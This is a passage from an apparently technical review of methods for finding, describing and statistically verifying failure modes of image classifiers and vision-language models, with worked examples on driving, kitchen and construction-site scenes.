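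One classifier recognised 97.3% of waterbirds in flight but 68.6% of those not in flight. Another detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with chest drains and 31% in those without. Summarising the errors alone would probably miss the second pattern, because radiologists' reports seldom mention the absence of equipment. *LADDER* finds it by looking for what appears in the successes but not in the errors.

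The method also works on patient records, which include details that a mammogram caption would not mention, such as age. GPT-4o read the records of correctly classified breast cancer patients and suggested that age mattered, and accuracy did differ by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "water" and "tube" out of the prompt to avoid giving away the answer. But they required GPT-4o to phrase each hypothesis as a claim that the classifier is making mistakes because it is biased towards some attribute. This format doesn't allow the answer "no clear pattern", so only the later test can rule out a bad hypothesis.

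Ghosh and colleagues report that *LADDER* found known problem groups more precisely than Domino and FACTS in all their experiments. Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they compared several methods with their own system, GH-ESD. On Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, 86% of the most typical images in *LADDER*'s groups belonged to the right group, compared with 100% for Domino and FACTS. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, *LADDER* beat Domino but not FACTS.

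### Repairing a classifier with the hypotheses

*LADDER* also uses its hypotheses to correct the classifier, a step called rectification. For each hypothesis, it estimates which images have the hypothesized attribute, assembles a balanced set and retrains only the classifier's last layer. This produces one corrected layer per hypothesis, and each new image is classified using the layer whose hypothesis it matches best.

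The usual measure of success is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as patients without chest drains:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of five other repair methods | *LADDER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 62.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% |
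| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

*LADDER* did this without group labels, which several of the other methods require. Replacing BLIP's captions with better ones from GPT-4o raised the result on Waterbirds further, from 91.4% to 93.1%.

These gains suggest that the hypotheses identified attributes the classifiers depended on, but they are weaker evidence that the wording of the hypotheses matters. When Zhang and colleagues used several methods to repair classifiers, Domino's groups led to 89.8% on Waterbirds and *LADDER*'s to 89.6%, although many of Domino's names for its groups are inaccurate. On CelebA, *LADDER* did better, with 87.8% against Domino's 82.7%. The repair procedures also differed, so the results don't depend on the descriptions alone.

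### Describing what a VLM wrongly adds

A useful description of a VLM's captioning failures has to include both the false statement and the kind of picture that prompts it. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) finds the statement first, then the kind of picture. It groups similar sentences from the captions, has a VLM check them against the pictures, and asks a language model to name the group with the most mismatches. It then groups the pictures that came with those sentences by appearance and, in the same way, names the group with the most mismatches.

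*Symbal* was tested on 420 collections of pictures and texts, each with a known error planted in it. For example, reports on X-rays with pacemakers might wrongly mention an enlarged heart. With five guesses at the kind of picture affected and five at the mistake in the text, *Symbal* got both right in 63.8% of the collections. GPT-OSS 120B, a language model that received a sample of each collection and had to find the pattern in one step, did so in at most 17.1%.

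*Symbal* named the false statement more often than the visual feature associated with it, probably because the statement was already in words. In everyday photographs, it named the statement in 94.2% of collections and the feature in 69.7%. For X-rays, the figures were 75.0% and 36.7%.

In captions from real models, *Symbal* found that LLaVA-1.5 was 3.1 times as likely to mention a handbag that wasn't there if the picture contained a bus. LLaVA-OneVision was 4.6 times as likely to get text wrong if the picture contained a sign. In ShareGPT4V, a collection of machine-written captions that developers use to train VLMs, false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely if the picture contained a table.

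Only the handbag is much of a surprise. A picture without a sign has little text to misread, and a model is unlikely to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. To show that signs are a particular weakness, Varma and colleagues would have to compare them with other text, such as writing on clothes or screens.

### Proposing from general knowledge and then testing

A language model can also propose failures before it has read any. In GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues designed for object detectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A small VLM also captions the area around individual objects in the data, and a language model turns recurring details into a second set of hypotheses about what hides, surrounds or resembles an object.

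The program then applies its slope test, which keeps the hypotheses for which errors rise as images fit them better. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed. "Very distant cars", which sounds at least as plausible, failed because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples to decide on a hypothesis about cars behind trees.

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues needed failures that people had already described. Three experienced researchers studied the errors that four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, made on more than 12,000 images. They defined 42 patterns, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the examples. The team then replaced all other errors with correct answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but a real model also makes errors that fit no pattern.

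On the detection half, 73% of the ten objects that best fitted a GH-ESD description belonged to the right pattern, compared with 63% for *HiBug2*, which combines tags. For the best five objects, the figures were 78% and 77%. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, 74% of them related to a known pattern, whereas *HiBug2* produced 3,666 combinations, 36% of them related. Gemini 2.5 Pro made these judgements and had also written hypotheses for GH-ESD, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own phrasing.

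Most of the result came from Gemini's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 62%, those based on the data alone scored 21%, and those based on both scored 73%. Tong and colleagues found nearly the reverse, and the difference between the models being studied, a detector here and an encoder there, probably explains much of this. People who work with detectors know that hidden and badly lit objects are hard to find, and the researchers who defined the benchmark had the same background knowledge. Few people would have guessed in 2023 that an encoder confuses "few" with "many". It may also matter that Gemini 2.5 Pro is much newer than GPT-4.

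A familiar idea is therefore a good candidate as long as someone tests it on the target model. One such idea, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", also helped repair a detector. Further training on all bicycle images raised the detector's average precision for bicycles (a standard score out of 100) from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that fit the description raised it to 33.6, although that run also used a different training method.

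### Training a model to ask hard questions

A VLM that answers questions can fail on an ordinary picture if the question is hard enough. In their 2026 study, Jain and colleagues, a different team from the one that looked for failure directions, train a second VLM to find such questions. This questioner looks at a picture and writes questions, the target VLM answers, and a verifier decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns. Its reward for a question is

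R = a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, meaning it is well formed, stands alone, depends on the picture and has a clear answer. C is 1 if the target answers correctly. The settings a and b control the size of the reward and the penalty. The first diversity term, d₁, is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest question the target has already got wrong for that picture. The second, d₂, is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions with the same opening words.

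Suppose a and b are both 1. A valid question has a similarity of 0.7 to an earlier one, and four others have begun with "How many". If the target answers it wrongly, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the target answers correctly, the reward is zero. For an invalid question, the questioner would receive a penalty of 1.

The table shows results on 1,000 photographs, with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. The failure discovery rate is the share of valid questions that the target answers wrongly.

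| How the questioner was prepared | Failure discovery rate | Skills the questions required |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2% | 109 |
| Training on existing tests of VLM weaknesses | 37.0% | 99 |
| Repeated training on its own successful questions | 38.4% | 103 |
| ConMe, which bases new questions on the target's first answers | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 126 |
| Existing tests, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 109 |

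Gemini 3 Flash did the marking, and its verdicts on the answers agreed with people's 75% of the time.

A higher discovery rate doesn't always mean a better search. Without the two diversity terms, the rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few forms of question, such as "How many", and the number of skills fell to 108. The rate also depends on the questioner's ability. Against the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was 29.4% with a 3B questioner and 39.0% with a 7B one. None of these rates measures how often the target fails on the questions people normally ask.

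### What a skill label leaves out

Jain and colleagues turn the questions into a taxonomy by asking a VLM which skills each one requires. A program groups thousands of answers, and a language model names the groups, for example "logo recognition" or "damage detection". The procedure covers every valid question, including those the target answered correctly, so the 126 skills are the ones the questions tested. The increase from 109 to 126 is therefore a 16% increase in skills tested, though the paper's conclusion treats it as a 16% increase in failures.

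The questions from reinforcement learning covered 11 skills that no other method tested. The target model's average failure rate on these skills was about 50.4%, less than 3 points above its 47.6% rate on all the reinforcement learning questions. It failed 61.2% of the time on "hierarchical reasoning", but its failure rate on most of the other skills was less than 5 points above the overall rate.

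Even a high failure rate wouldn't show that the skill in the label was the one the model lacked, because the questions required 3.3 skills on average and a wrong answer counted against all of them. In one example, the target has to identify the traffic light that is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which requires finding the lights, the train and the sign, and then working out two directions.

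Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong when it only has to locate an object, and 60 of another 100 when it also has to compare positions. The label "object localisation" applies to all 200 questions, so its failure rate is 35%, even though 60 of the 70 errors occur when the model also has to compare positions. Comparing questions with and without each skill would show this pattern, which the label alone does not.

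The results also show that questions under one skill label can differ widely in difficulty. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 23.5% of the questions about recognising user interfaces that the 3B questioner generated, and on 50.0% of those from the 7B questioner. The target and the skill were the same, so something else about the 7B questioner's questions must have made them harder. A developer who knows only that the model is weak at "UI recognition" can't tell which screens to avoid.

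*ProbeLLM* (2026), a study of text models, sets a higher standard by requiring a failure mode to capture how the model goes wrong, not just the topic of the input. Some categories in *FuzzingRL* (2026), another search for VLM failures that uses reinforcement learning, come closer to this standard. One covers models that follow common sense despite clear visual evidence against it, such as by answering that a hand with six fingers has five. This describes the mistake as well as the task, but the search didn't discover the categories, which come from a preset framework of 24 abilities.

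### Agents that revise their hypotheses

A single test can be used to reject a description but not to improve it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that uses failed tests to write better descriptions. SAIA is the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for querying a vision model and for generating and editing pictures.

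In one case, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. A separate copy of the language model wrote prompts for pictures of teddy bears inside and outside such settings, and an image generator made the pictures. The detector's scores did not separate the two groups as predicted. The highest scores went to pictures of children playing with teddy bears, so SAIA tested that idea next. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

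Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models, each built to rely on a known attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's final descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of systems that never revise. When GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth, it preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time for models that relied strongly on their attribute, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

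"Barrier in fog" combines two concepts, so SAIA's results with pairs are especially relevant. On five models that responded fully only when two attributes appeared together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, it found both attributes in 80% of cases. On five others for which either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped once it had a description that worked. A version without revision never found both. An agent like this may therefore give a tester one correct description and miss a second failure.

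SAIA also did worse when the planted attribute was unusual, as in an apron detector that responded to men rather than women. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limited the hypotheses it tried. In existing models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding would matter to a self-driving car company, but it concerns the detector's confidence, so the company would still have to count the pedestrians the detector misses away from crosswalks.

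Similar methods exist for software agents. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turns an explanation of a failure into new tasks that keep the supposed cause but change everything else, then runs the same agent on them. It produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 explained failures. Doing this for a VLM would require new questions and new pictures that keep the supposed cause intact.

### Vague, recalled and unsupported descriptions

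For the driving company, summarising would take the least work, since captions of all 80 errors fit into one prompt. Contrasting the errors with correct answers takes only a little more work and keeps parked cars out of the description. Proposing and testing takes the most work, but only it can reject a description that sounds right but is wrong. A language model might produce at least three kinds of bad description for the company.

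The language model might write "difficult visual conditions", which is true but too vague to help a driver. A prompt can discourage this. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which classifies the errors of text models, instructs the language model to avoid overlapping or invented categories and to label unclear cases "Hard to Analyze". Yet the same prompt also instructs it to prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". The broader label suits a taxonomy that covers many subjects, but a doctor would learn more from the narrower one.

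The language model might instead write "small, distant objects", a weakness that many papers report, whether or not the assistant has it. The company can check by running the same prompt without the errors, and again with a random sample of images, much as Tong and colleagues did. If the model gives "small, distant objects" each time, the 80 errors are not evidence for that description, and the company needs to test it separately.

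The language model might instead write that the assistant mistakes the barrier's reflective stripes for brake lights. This explanation is specific and easy to picture, but nothing in the captions supports it. Language models have been poor at finding causes in a related task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) asked several to identify the root cause of software agents' failures, and the best, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. Newer models may do better, but even a fluent explanation is a hypothesis until it is tested. To test this one, the company would need pictures of the same barrier with and without the stripes.

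Contrasting and testing can't make up for details that the captioning model misses. If it misses thin fog in the street images, as the assistant may, the word "fog" won't appear in the captions, and a language model that reads only those captions will have no evidence for proposing it.

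## Checking that the described failure is real and recurs on new inputs

A clearly worded description can still be false. "Barrier in fog" would be false if the verifier had marked the assistant's correct answers as wrong, or if the assistant had just happened to do badly on the 50 test images. Testing on new images can reveal a chance result, but a faulty verifier will repeat its mistakes on them, so the company has to check the verdicts separately.

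### When the errors were not errors

Chaudhary and colleagues reviewed 200 of REVELIO's kitchen images. By the program's rules, the VLM had answered 21 of them wrongly. The reviewers attributed four of these errors to faulty images, such as one of a tipped glass with no visible spill. In another seven, the label was debatable. These images showed a toddler near an electrical outlet with a safety cover. Under the rule, there was no risk of a shock, but the VLM answered that there was, and the cover was hard to make out in several of the images.

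Leaving out those 11 images gives 10 errors in 189, so the failure rate falls from 10.5% to 5.3%. The two reviewers agreed on every image, but both were on the research team and could see the expected answer. Having outsiders answer the questions themselves would have been a stronger check.

Debatable labels distort the results of a search more than those of a random sample, because the search concentrates on whatever produces errors. The five worst kitchen combinations that REVELIO's beam search found for Gemini 3 Flash with high thinking all include a covered outlet and a standing toddler. "Sees a shock risk when a toddler is near a covered outlet" is a clear description, but some parents would agree with the model that there is a risk.

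The driving labels have firmer support. In simulations of 200 scenes, the car hit the obstacle whenever the model chose to continue towards it, and hit nearby obstacles when the model only slowed down. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistake with distant barriers in fog was to make an emergency stop where the rule calls for slowing down, which is not one of the three kinds of mistake the researchers list. The prompt reserves emergency stops for things in the lane "within a few meters", and slowing down for hazards "not immediately in my path". A barrier across the lane 20 metres ahead fits neither option well. Sonnet was probably too cautious, but the simulations don't establish this.

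For open-ended questions, the verifier is usually another VLM. Jain and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with five human judgements per example. People agreed with 75% of its 1,200 verdicts on whether an answer was correct and 80% of its 2,000 verdicts on whether a question was valid. The paper calls this strong agreement. However, if Gemini and the people each judged about half the answers incorrect, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 75% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

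Such disagreement could change a failure rate greatly or hardly at all. Gemini marked 47.6% of the answers wrong when the questions came from reinforcement learning. Suppose people would correctly disagree with a quarter of all its verdicts on those answers. If every disagreement were over a correct answer marked wrong, the true failure rate would be 22.6%. If Gemini had marked equal numbers of correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, the rate would still be 47.6%. The rate for a single skill could be further off. For example, a judge that misreads small signs would make "sign recognition" look like a weakness of every model it marks.

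### Correcting for an imperfect verifier

Two properties of the verifier determine how far the observed failure rate is from the true one. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of right answers that it marks right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation, which for failure rates is

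observed rate = q₁ × true rate + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. A true failure rate of 60% would appear as 56%, which is close enough for most purposes. But for a strong model that is wrong on 2% of images, the observed rate would be 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the recorded errors would be right answers, and a program that clustered or summarised them would mostly describe the verifier's weaknesses.

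*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) rearranges the relation to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.60. q₀ and q₁ come from a sample of answers that people have marked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the verifier is little better than guessing. Using the same values for several models also assumes the verifier is equally reliable on all of them.

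A similar assumption can invalidate the test of a description, because fog may make the verifier less accurate too. Suppose that on foggy barriers the verifier flags 90% of wrong answers but passes only 60% of right ones, and that the assistant fails on just 8% of these images, the same as its average. The observed failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 44%. Correcting this with the 95% specificity from ordinary streets would give 46%, even further from the true 8%. The sample that people mark must therefore include foggy barriers.

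Another correction starts from the human verdicts and uses the verifier only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (verifier's rate on all other images − verifier's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find errors on 30 of 100 images of foggy barriers, and the verifier marks 40% of those images and 44% of another 1,000 as errors. With λ set to 1, the estimated error rate is 30% plus the 4-point difference between the verifier's rates, or 34%. In practice, λ is set by a formula that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

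Wrong labels can also hide failures. The POPE benchmark asks whether an object is in a picture and takes its answers from the labels of an older photo collection. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled its 500 pictures. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Some scooters were labelled as motorcycles, and some parsley as broccoli. A VLM that made the same mistake received credit for it, so no search that relied on the old labels could have found the mistake. In the part of the benchmark that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, correcting the labels nearly doubled most models' false alarms. Ovis2-8B's rose from 22 to 45.

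Only 1.7% of the official "no" labels were wrong, but these can account for many of an accurate model's apparent errors. The object was present in a quarter of PaliGemma's apparent false alarms, and Augustin and colleagues found another 22.6% ambiguous, so only about half were clear errors.

### How often luck produces a failure mode

Even with a perfect verifier, a program that tests hundreds of combinations will find some with high failure rates by chance. REVELIO needed only three failures in five scenes to flag a set of concepts. For a set with a true failure rate of 20%, the chance of this is

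P(3 or more of 5) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Among 200 such sets, about 12 would pass by luck. Requiring six failures in ten scenes, still a 60% failure rate, cuts the chance of such a pass to 0.6%. The same budget then covers only 100 sets, and on average fewer than one of them would pass.

Sorting the results by failure rate puts sets that failed unusually often by chance at the top. If all 200 sets had a true failure rate of 20%, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one failed on four or five of its five scenes. Such a set would top the list with a measured failure rate of 80% or more, but it would fail on only about 20% of new scenes.

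A confidence interval shows how much a result leaves open. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard choice for counts of failures, gives these 95% intervals:

| Failures | Observed rate | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45–74% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |

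When all n scenes fail, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.48 for five scenes and 0.83 for 20. The 30 failures in 50 images of "barrier in fog" leave little doubt that the assistant fails more often there than its average of 8%, as long as the company didn't pick the description from hundreds of others. They are much weaker evidence that the failure rate is above 50%.

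A program can also miss failure modes by chance. A set with a true failure rate of 80% has a 5.8% chance of producing fewer than three failures in five scenes, and a 3.3% chance of producing fewer than six in ten. If the true rate is 60%, the chance of a miss is about a third with either number of scenes.

### REVELIO's failures on new scenes

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the ten sets with the highest failure rates from each search, using 20 new scenes per set. The table shows the average failure rates, where "GP" is the Gaussian-process method.

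| Target model | Driving: random | Driving: beam | Driving: GP | Kitchen: random | Kitchen: beam | Kitchen: GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 82.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 56.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 27.5% | 39.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 48.5% | 78.0% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 51.0% | 74.0% | 94.0% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 43.5% |
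| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 12.5% | 2.17% | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26.5% | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 33.5% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 42.5% |

In driving, the ten worst failures found by the Gaussian process recurred on 94 to 100% of new scenes for every model. Luck can't explain them, but a debatable rule for what counts as a failure still could.

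In kitchens, 14 of the 16 averages for beam search and the Gaussian process are below the 60% threshold for a failure mode. This is partly because most of these searches had flagged fewer than ten sets, so the ten worst must have included some that didn't meet the threshold. For Gemini with low thinking, the Gaussian process had flagged only one set.

That excuse doesn't apply to the lowest figure, the 2.17% for Claude Sonnet, because beam search had flagged about 16 sets for this model. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since a set with a true failure rate of 2% would fail on three of five scenes only about once in 10,000 tries. Four of the five worst sets the paper lists for this search are also among the five worst from the Gaussian process, whose top ten failed on 74.5% of new scenes. Ten sets of 20 answers also can't produce 2.17%, only multiples of 0.5%. The pictures, the questions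 or the scoring probably changed between the search and the new test. Someone who gets a result like this should look for such a change before dropping the description.

When the researchers doubled the number of scenes per set for Gemini with medium thinking, the average failure rate fell along with the share of sets flagged:

| Search | Sets flagged: 5 scenes | Sets flagged: 10 scenes | Average failure rate: 5 scenes | Average failure rate: 10 scenes |
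|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, beam | 6.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% |
| Driving, GP | 10.5% | 4.5% | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| Kitchen, beam | 24.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.7% |
| Kitchen, GP | 10.0% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the drop to more reliable estimates. That can explain why fewer sets were flagged, but not why the average failure rate fell, since using more scenes doesn't make the model more accurate. More likely, the shorter searches reached fewer of the difficult combinations. The kitchen figures are also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 13.2% for beam search and 4.5% for the Gaussian process with the same five scenes.

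Another of their experiments suggests that luck accounts for only some of the flagged sets. If most of them had true failure rates near 20%, raising the threshold from three failures in five (60%) to four in five (80%) would remove almost nine-tenths of them. But the researchers report that the number of failure modes levels off between those thresholds.

### What to compare the failures with

A large sample gives a precise failure rate, but the rate means little without a comparison. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, tested two small VLMs on 200 simulated scenes per condition. The table shows 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

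| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA-1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |

The scenes in clear weather show that Qwen2-VL doesn't fail on right turns in general. It doesn't fail in rain in general either, since both models did better in the rain on questions about stopping. Both comparisons are consistent with the description "fails on right turns in heavy rain".

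But a right turn was possible in every scene, so a model that always answered "no" in the rain would have failed every time. In the example shown, Qwen2-VL advises against the turn because visibility is poor. This may be excessive caution, or a reasonable answer to a slightly different question. Adding scenes in which something blocks the turn would show whether the model's answers in the rain still depend on what is on the road.

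The driving company needs the same two comparisons. Testing the assistant on barriers in clear weather would show whether the fog makes a difference, and testing it on foggy scenes where the car should stop would show whether it simply stops whenever there is fog.

### Faults in generated test images

Simulators and image generators can produce as many new images matching a failure description as a tester wants. Rezaei and colleagues used a generator to check PRIME's descriptions of an image classifier's failures. For each of 17 kinds of animal, they chose two combinations of tags that were hard for the classifier and two that were easy. A language model turned each combination into captions, and the generator drew 50 pictures from each caption. The classifier did worse on pictures of the hard combinations. The researchers had first trained the generator on the kind of photographs the classifier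 normally sees. Without that step, the classifier might have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar, regardless of their tags.

Generated images don't always show what the prompt asks for. In the review of 200 kitchen images, the VLM answered correctly on 37 images that reviewers had marked as faulty, and four other faulty images led to errors. At least a fifth of the sample therefore had visible defects. Most of these evidently didn't affect the answer, but a question about a spill can't be answered correctly if the image doesn't show the spill.

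A simulator places objects exactly where the program specifies, but every scene has the simulator's visual style. Town02, the simulated town in many of Gemini's worst driving failures, will look the same in the next 20 scenes as in the first five, so a failure that recurs there might not occur on any real street. Rebuilding some of the scenes in a real car, as Sorokin and Friedl did, is a useful check but is too slow for hundreds of descriptions.

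Real photographs avoid this problem, but their labels can still be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues tested PRIME on photographs it hadn't used, which they selected with the same tagging model and the same tags. If the tagger regularly labels dry grass as sand, it will do so in both sets, and a failure on dry grass will recur but be described as a failure on sand.

### A procedure for testing a description

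For "barrier in fog", the company could proceed as follows:

1. **Separate discovery from testing.** Setting aside half of the original 1,000 images for the test would leave about 25 foggy barriers, and 15 failures among them would be compatible with any true rate from 39% to 79%. Filming 50 new ones is better.
2. **Fix the claim in advance.** The company writes down the description, the question and the failure rate that would confirm it, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
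3. **Collect inputs without looking at the answers.** Someone who hasn't seen the assistant's answers films or selects every scene that matches. Fifty frames from one drive past one barrier are closer to one observation than to 50. Augustin and colleagues removed near-copies for this reason when they searched the web for pictures similar to each failure.
4. **Add a comparison group.** The company films 50 barriers on the same streets in clear weather. If the assistant fails on 28 of the foggy barriers and five of the clear ones, the intervals are 41–70% and 3–22%, which don't overlap.
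5. **Vary the question.** PaliGemma's errors in DASH depended heavily on the wording, but two versions of LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered "yes" about 80% of the time across 11 wordings, with little variation.
6. **Allow for the number of tests.** Suppose the company tests ten descriptions on 20 images each, and wants at most a 5% chance that any description with a true failure rate of 20% or less passes. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. Each description then needs at least ten failures in 20. With 200 descriptions, each would need 12.
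7. **Have people check a sample.** They should mark some answers that the verifier passed as well as some that it rejected, because otherwise they can't find the errors it missed. They should also answer each question before they see the verifier's verdict.

The correction in step 6 depends only on how many descriptions reach the new test, not on how many the search covered. A company can therefore search widely with a few images per description, then use most of its budget to test a short list. The five-scene searches in REVELIO are reasonable for the first stage, as long as nobody treats their failure rates as final.

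The company needs to test the assistant again after an update. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the failure rate on questions about small differences fell from 58.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 12.2% for the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions about signs, it fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. They trained the questioner separately against each model, so some of the change may come from differences in the questions. For a fair comparison, the company should give both versions of the assistant the same images, and add new ones in case the developers trained the new version on the old set.

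Some descriptions will need rewriting as well as retesting. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a larger model used fresh failures to rewrite the list of a small VLM's weaknesses after each round of training. By the end, it had rewritten every hypothesis on the original list and added kinds of failure missing from it, including refusals to answer and garbled arithmetic.

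## Checking whether the description names the cause

"Barrier in fog" can predict the driving assistant's errors on new images without naming their cause. The cause may be the low contrast that fog produces, in which case the assistant would also fail on barriers at dusk or seen through a dirty lens. Or the company may have filmed most of its foggy images in one town, whose unusual barriers cause errors in any weather. Minimality is only weak evidence that a description names the cause, since the word "fog" may be necessary only because it picks out the images from that town.

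Testers have two ways to check whether the named concept causes the failure. They can change that concept and leave the rest of the input alone, which works on any model. They can also examine the model's internal activity, but this requires access to its weights, so outsiders can't do it for Claude or Gemini.

### Changing only the fog

Suppose the company renders 50 barrier scenes in a simulator, once in clear weather and once in fog, with the same vehicles, road and camera position. The assistant is wrong on six of the clear versions and 28 of the foggy ones:

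| | Wrong in clear weather | Right in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in fog | 4 | 24 |
| Right in fog | 2 | 20 |

The 26 scenes on which only one version goes wrong carry the information. If fog made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the wrong one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 would be

2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00001

The numbers in brackets count the ways that none, one or two of the 26 scenes could go against the trend. The fog clearly causes errors in the simulator, but the test doesn't show which property of fog is responsible. The company could next lower the contrast of the clear versions as much as the fog did, without adding fog. If the assistant then fails on about 27 of them, "low-contrast barriers" is the better description, and the company should also test the assistant at dusk. If it fails on about seven, contrast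 alone doesn't explain the errors. Moving the same scenes to another simulated town would test the other suspicion.

A simulator gives the tightest control but the least realistic pictures. Editing starts from real photographs, but may leave traces that affect the model's answer. A fixed roadside camera can photograph the same barrier on foggy and clear mornings without editing, but the light, the traffic and the wetness of the road will change along with the fog.

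### Moving a worker away from an excavator

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) edited photographs to find out why VLMs raise false alarms on building sites. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to answer "hazard" or "safe" depending on whether a worker was close enough to an excavator to be struck. Both often answered "hazard" for workers who were well clear of the machine. An obvious explanation is that the models misjudge distance.

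For each scene, Zhou's program cut one worker out of the photograph, removed all the workers and filled in the gaps. It then pasted the same worker back, either near the excavator or far from it, and kept a third version with no worker. It measured distance as

d = distance between the centres of worker and excavator / √(area of the box around the excavator)

If the excavator's box measured 400 by 225 pixels, a worker 660 pixels away would be at 660/300 = 2.2, which is about the median for the "far" versions. The median for the "near" versions was 0.79.

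The table shows the results for 355 scenes. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to answer "hazard" than "safe". A score of 0.69 means "hazard" is twice as likely, and a negative score means "safe" is more likely.

| Version of the scene | Qwen: "hazard" answers | Qwen: average score | InternVL: "hazard" answers | InternVL: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11.0% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
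| Worker far away | 76.1% | 0.69 | 100% | 8.03 |
| Worker nearby | 84.8% | 1.31 | 100% | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker close to the excavator raised it by another 0.62. The false alarms therefore depend more on a worker and an excavator appearing together than on the distance between them. Even among the most distant quarter of workers, at 3.5 to 20.6 on Zhou's scale, Qwen answered "hazard" 66.3% of the time. "Raises false alarms about distant workers" correctly describes where Qwen fails, but someone who took it to mean that Qwen measures distance badly would probably try the wrong fix.

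By contrast, an excavator and a question about danger were enough to make InternVL answer "hazard", even when there was no worker to hit. The two changes therefore affected its scores but not its answers.

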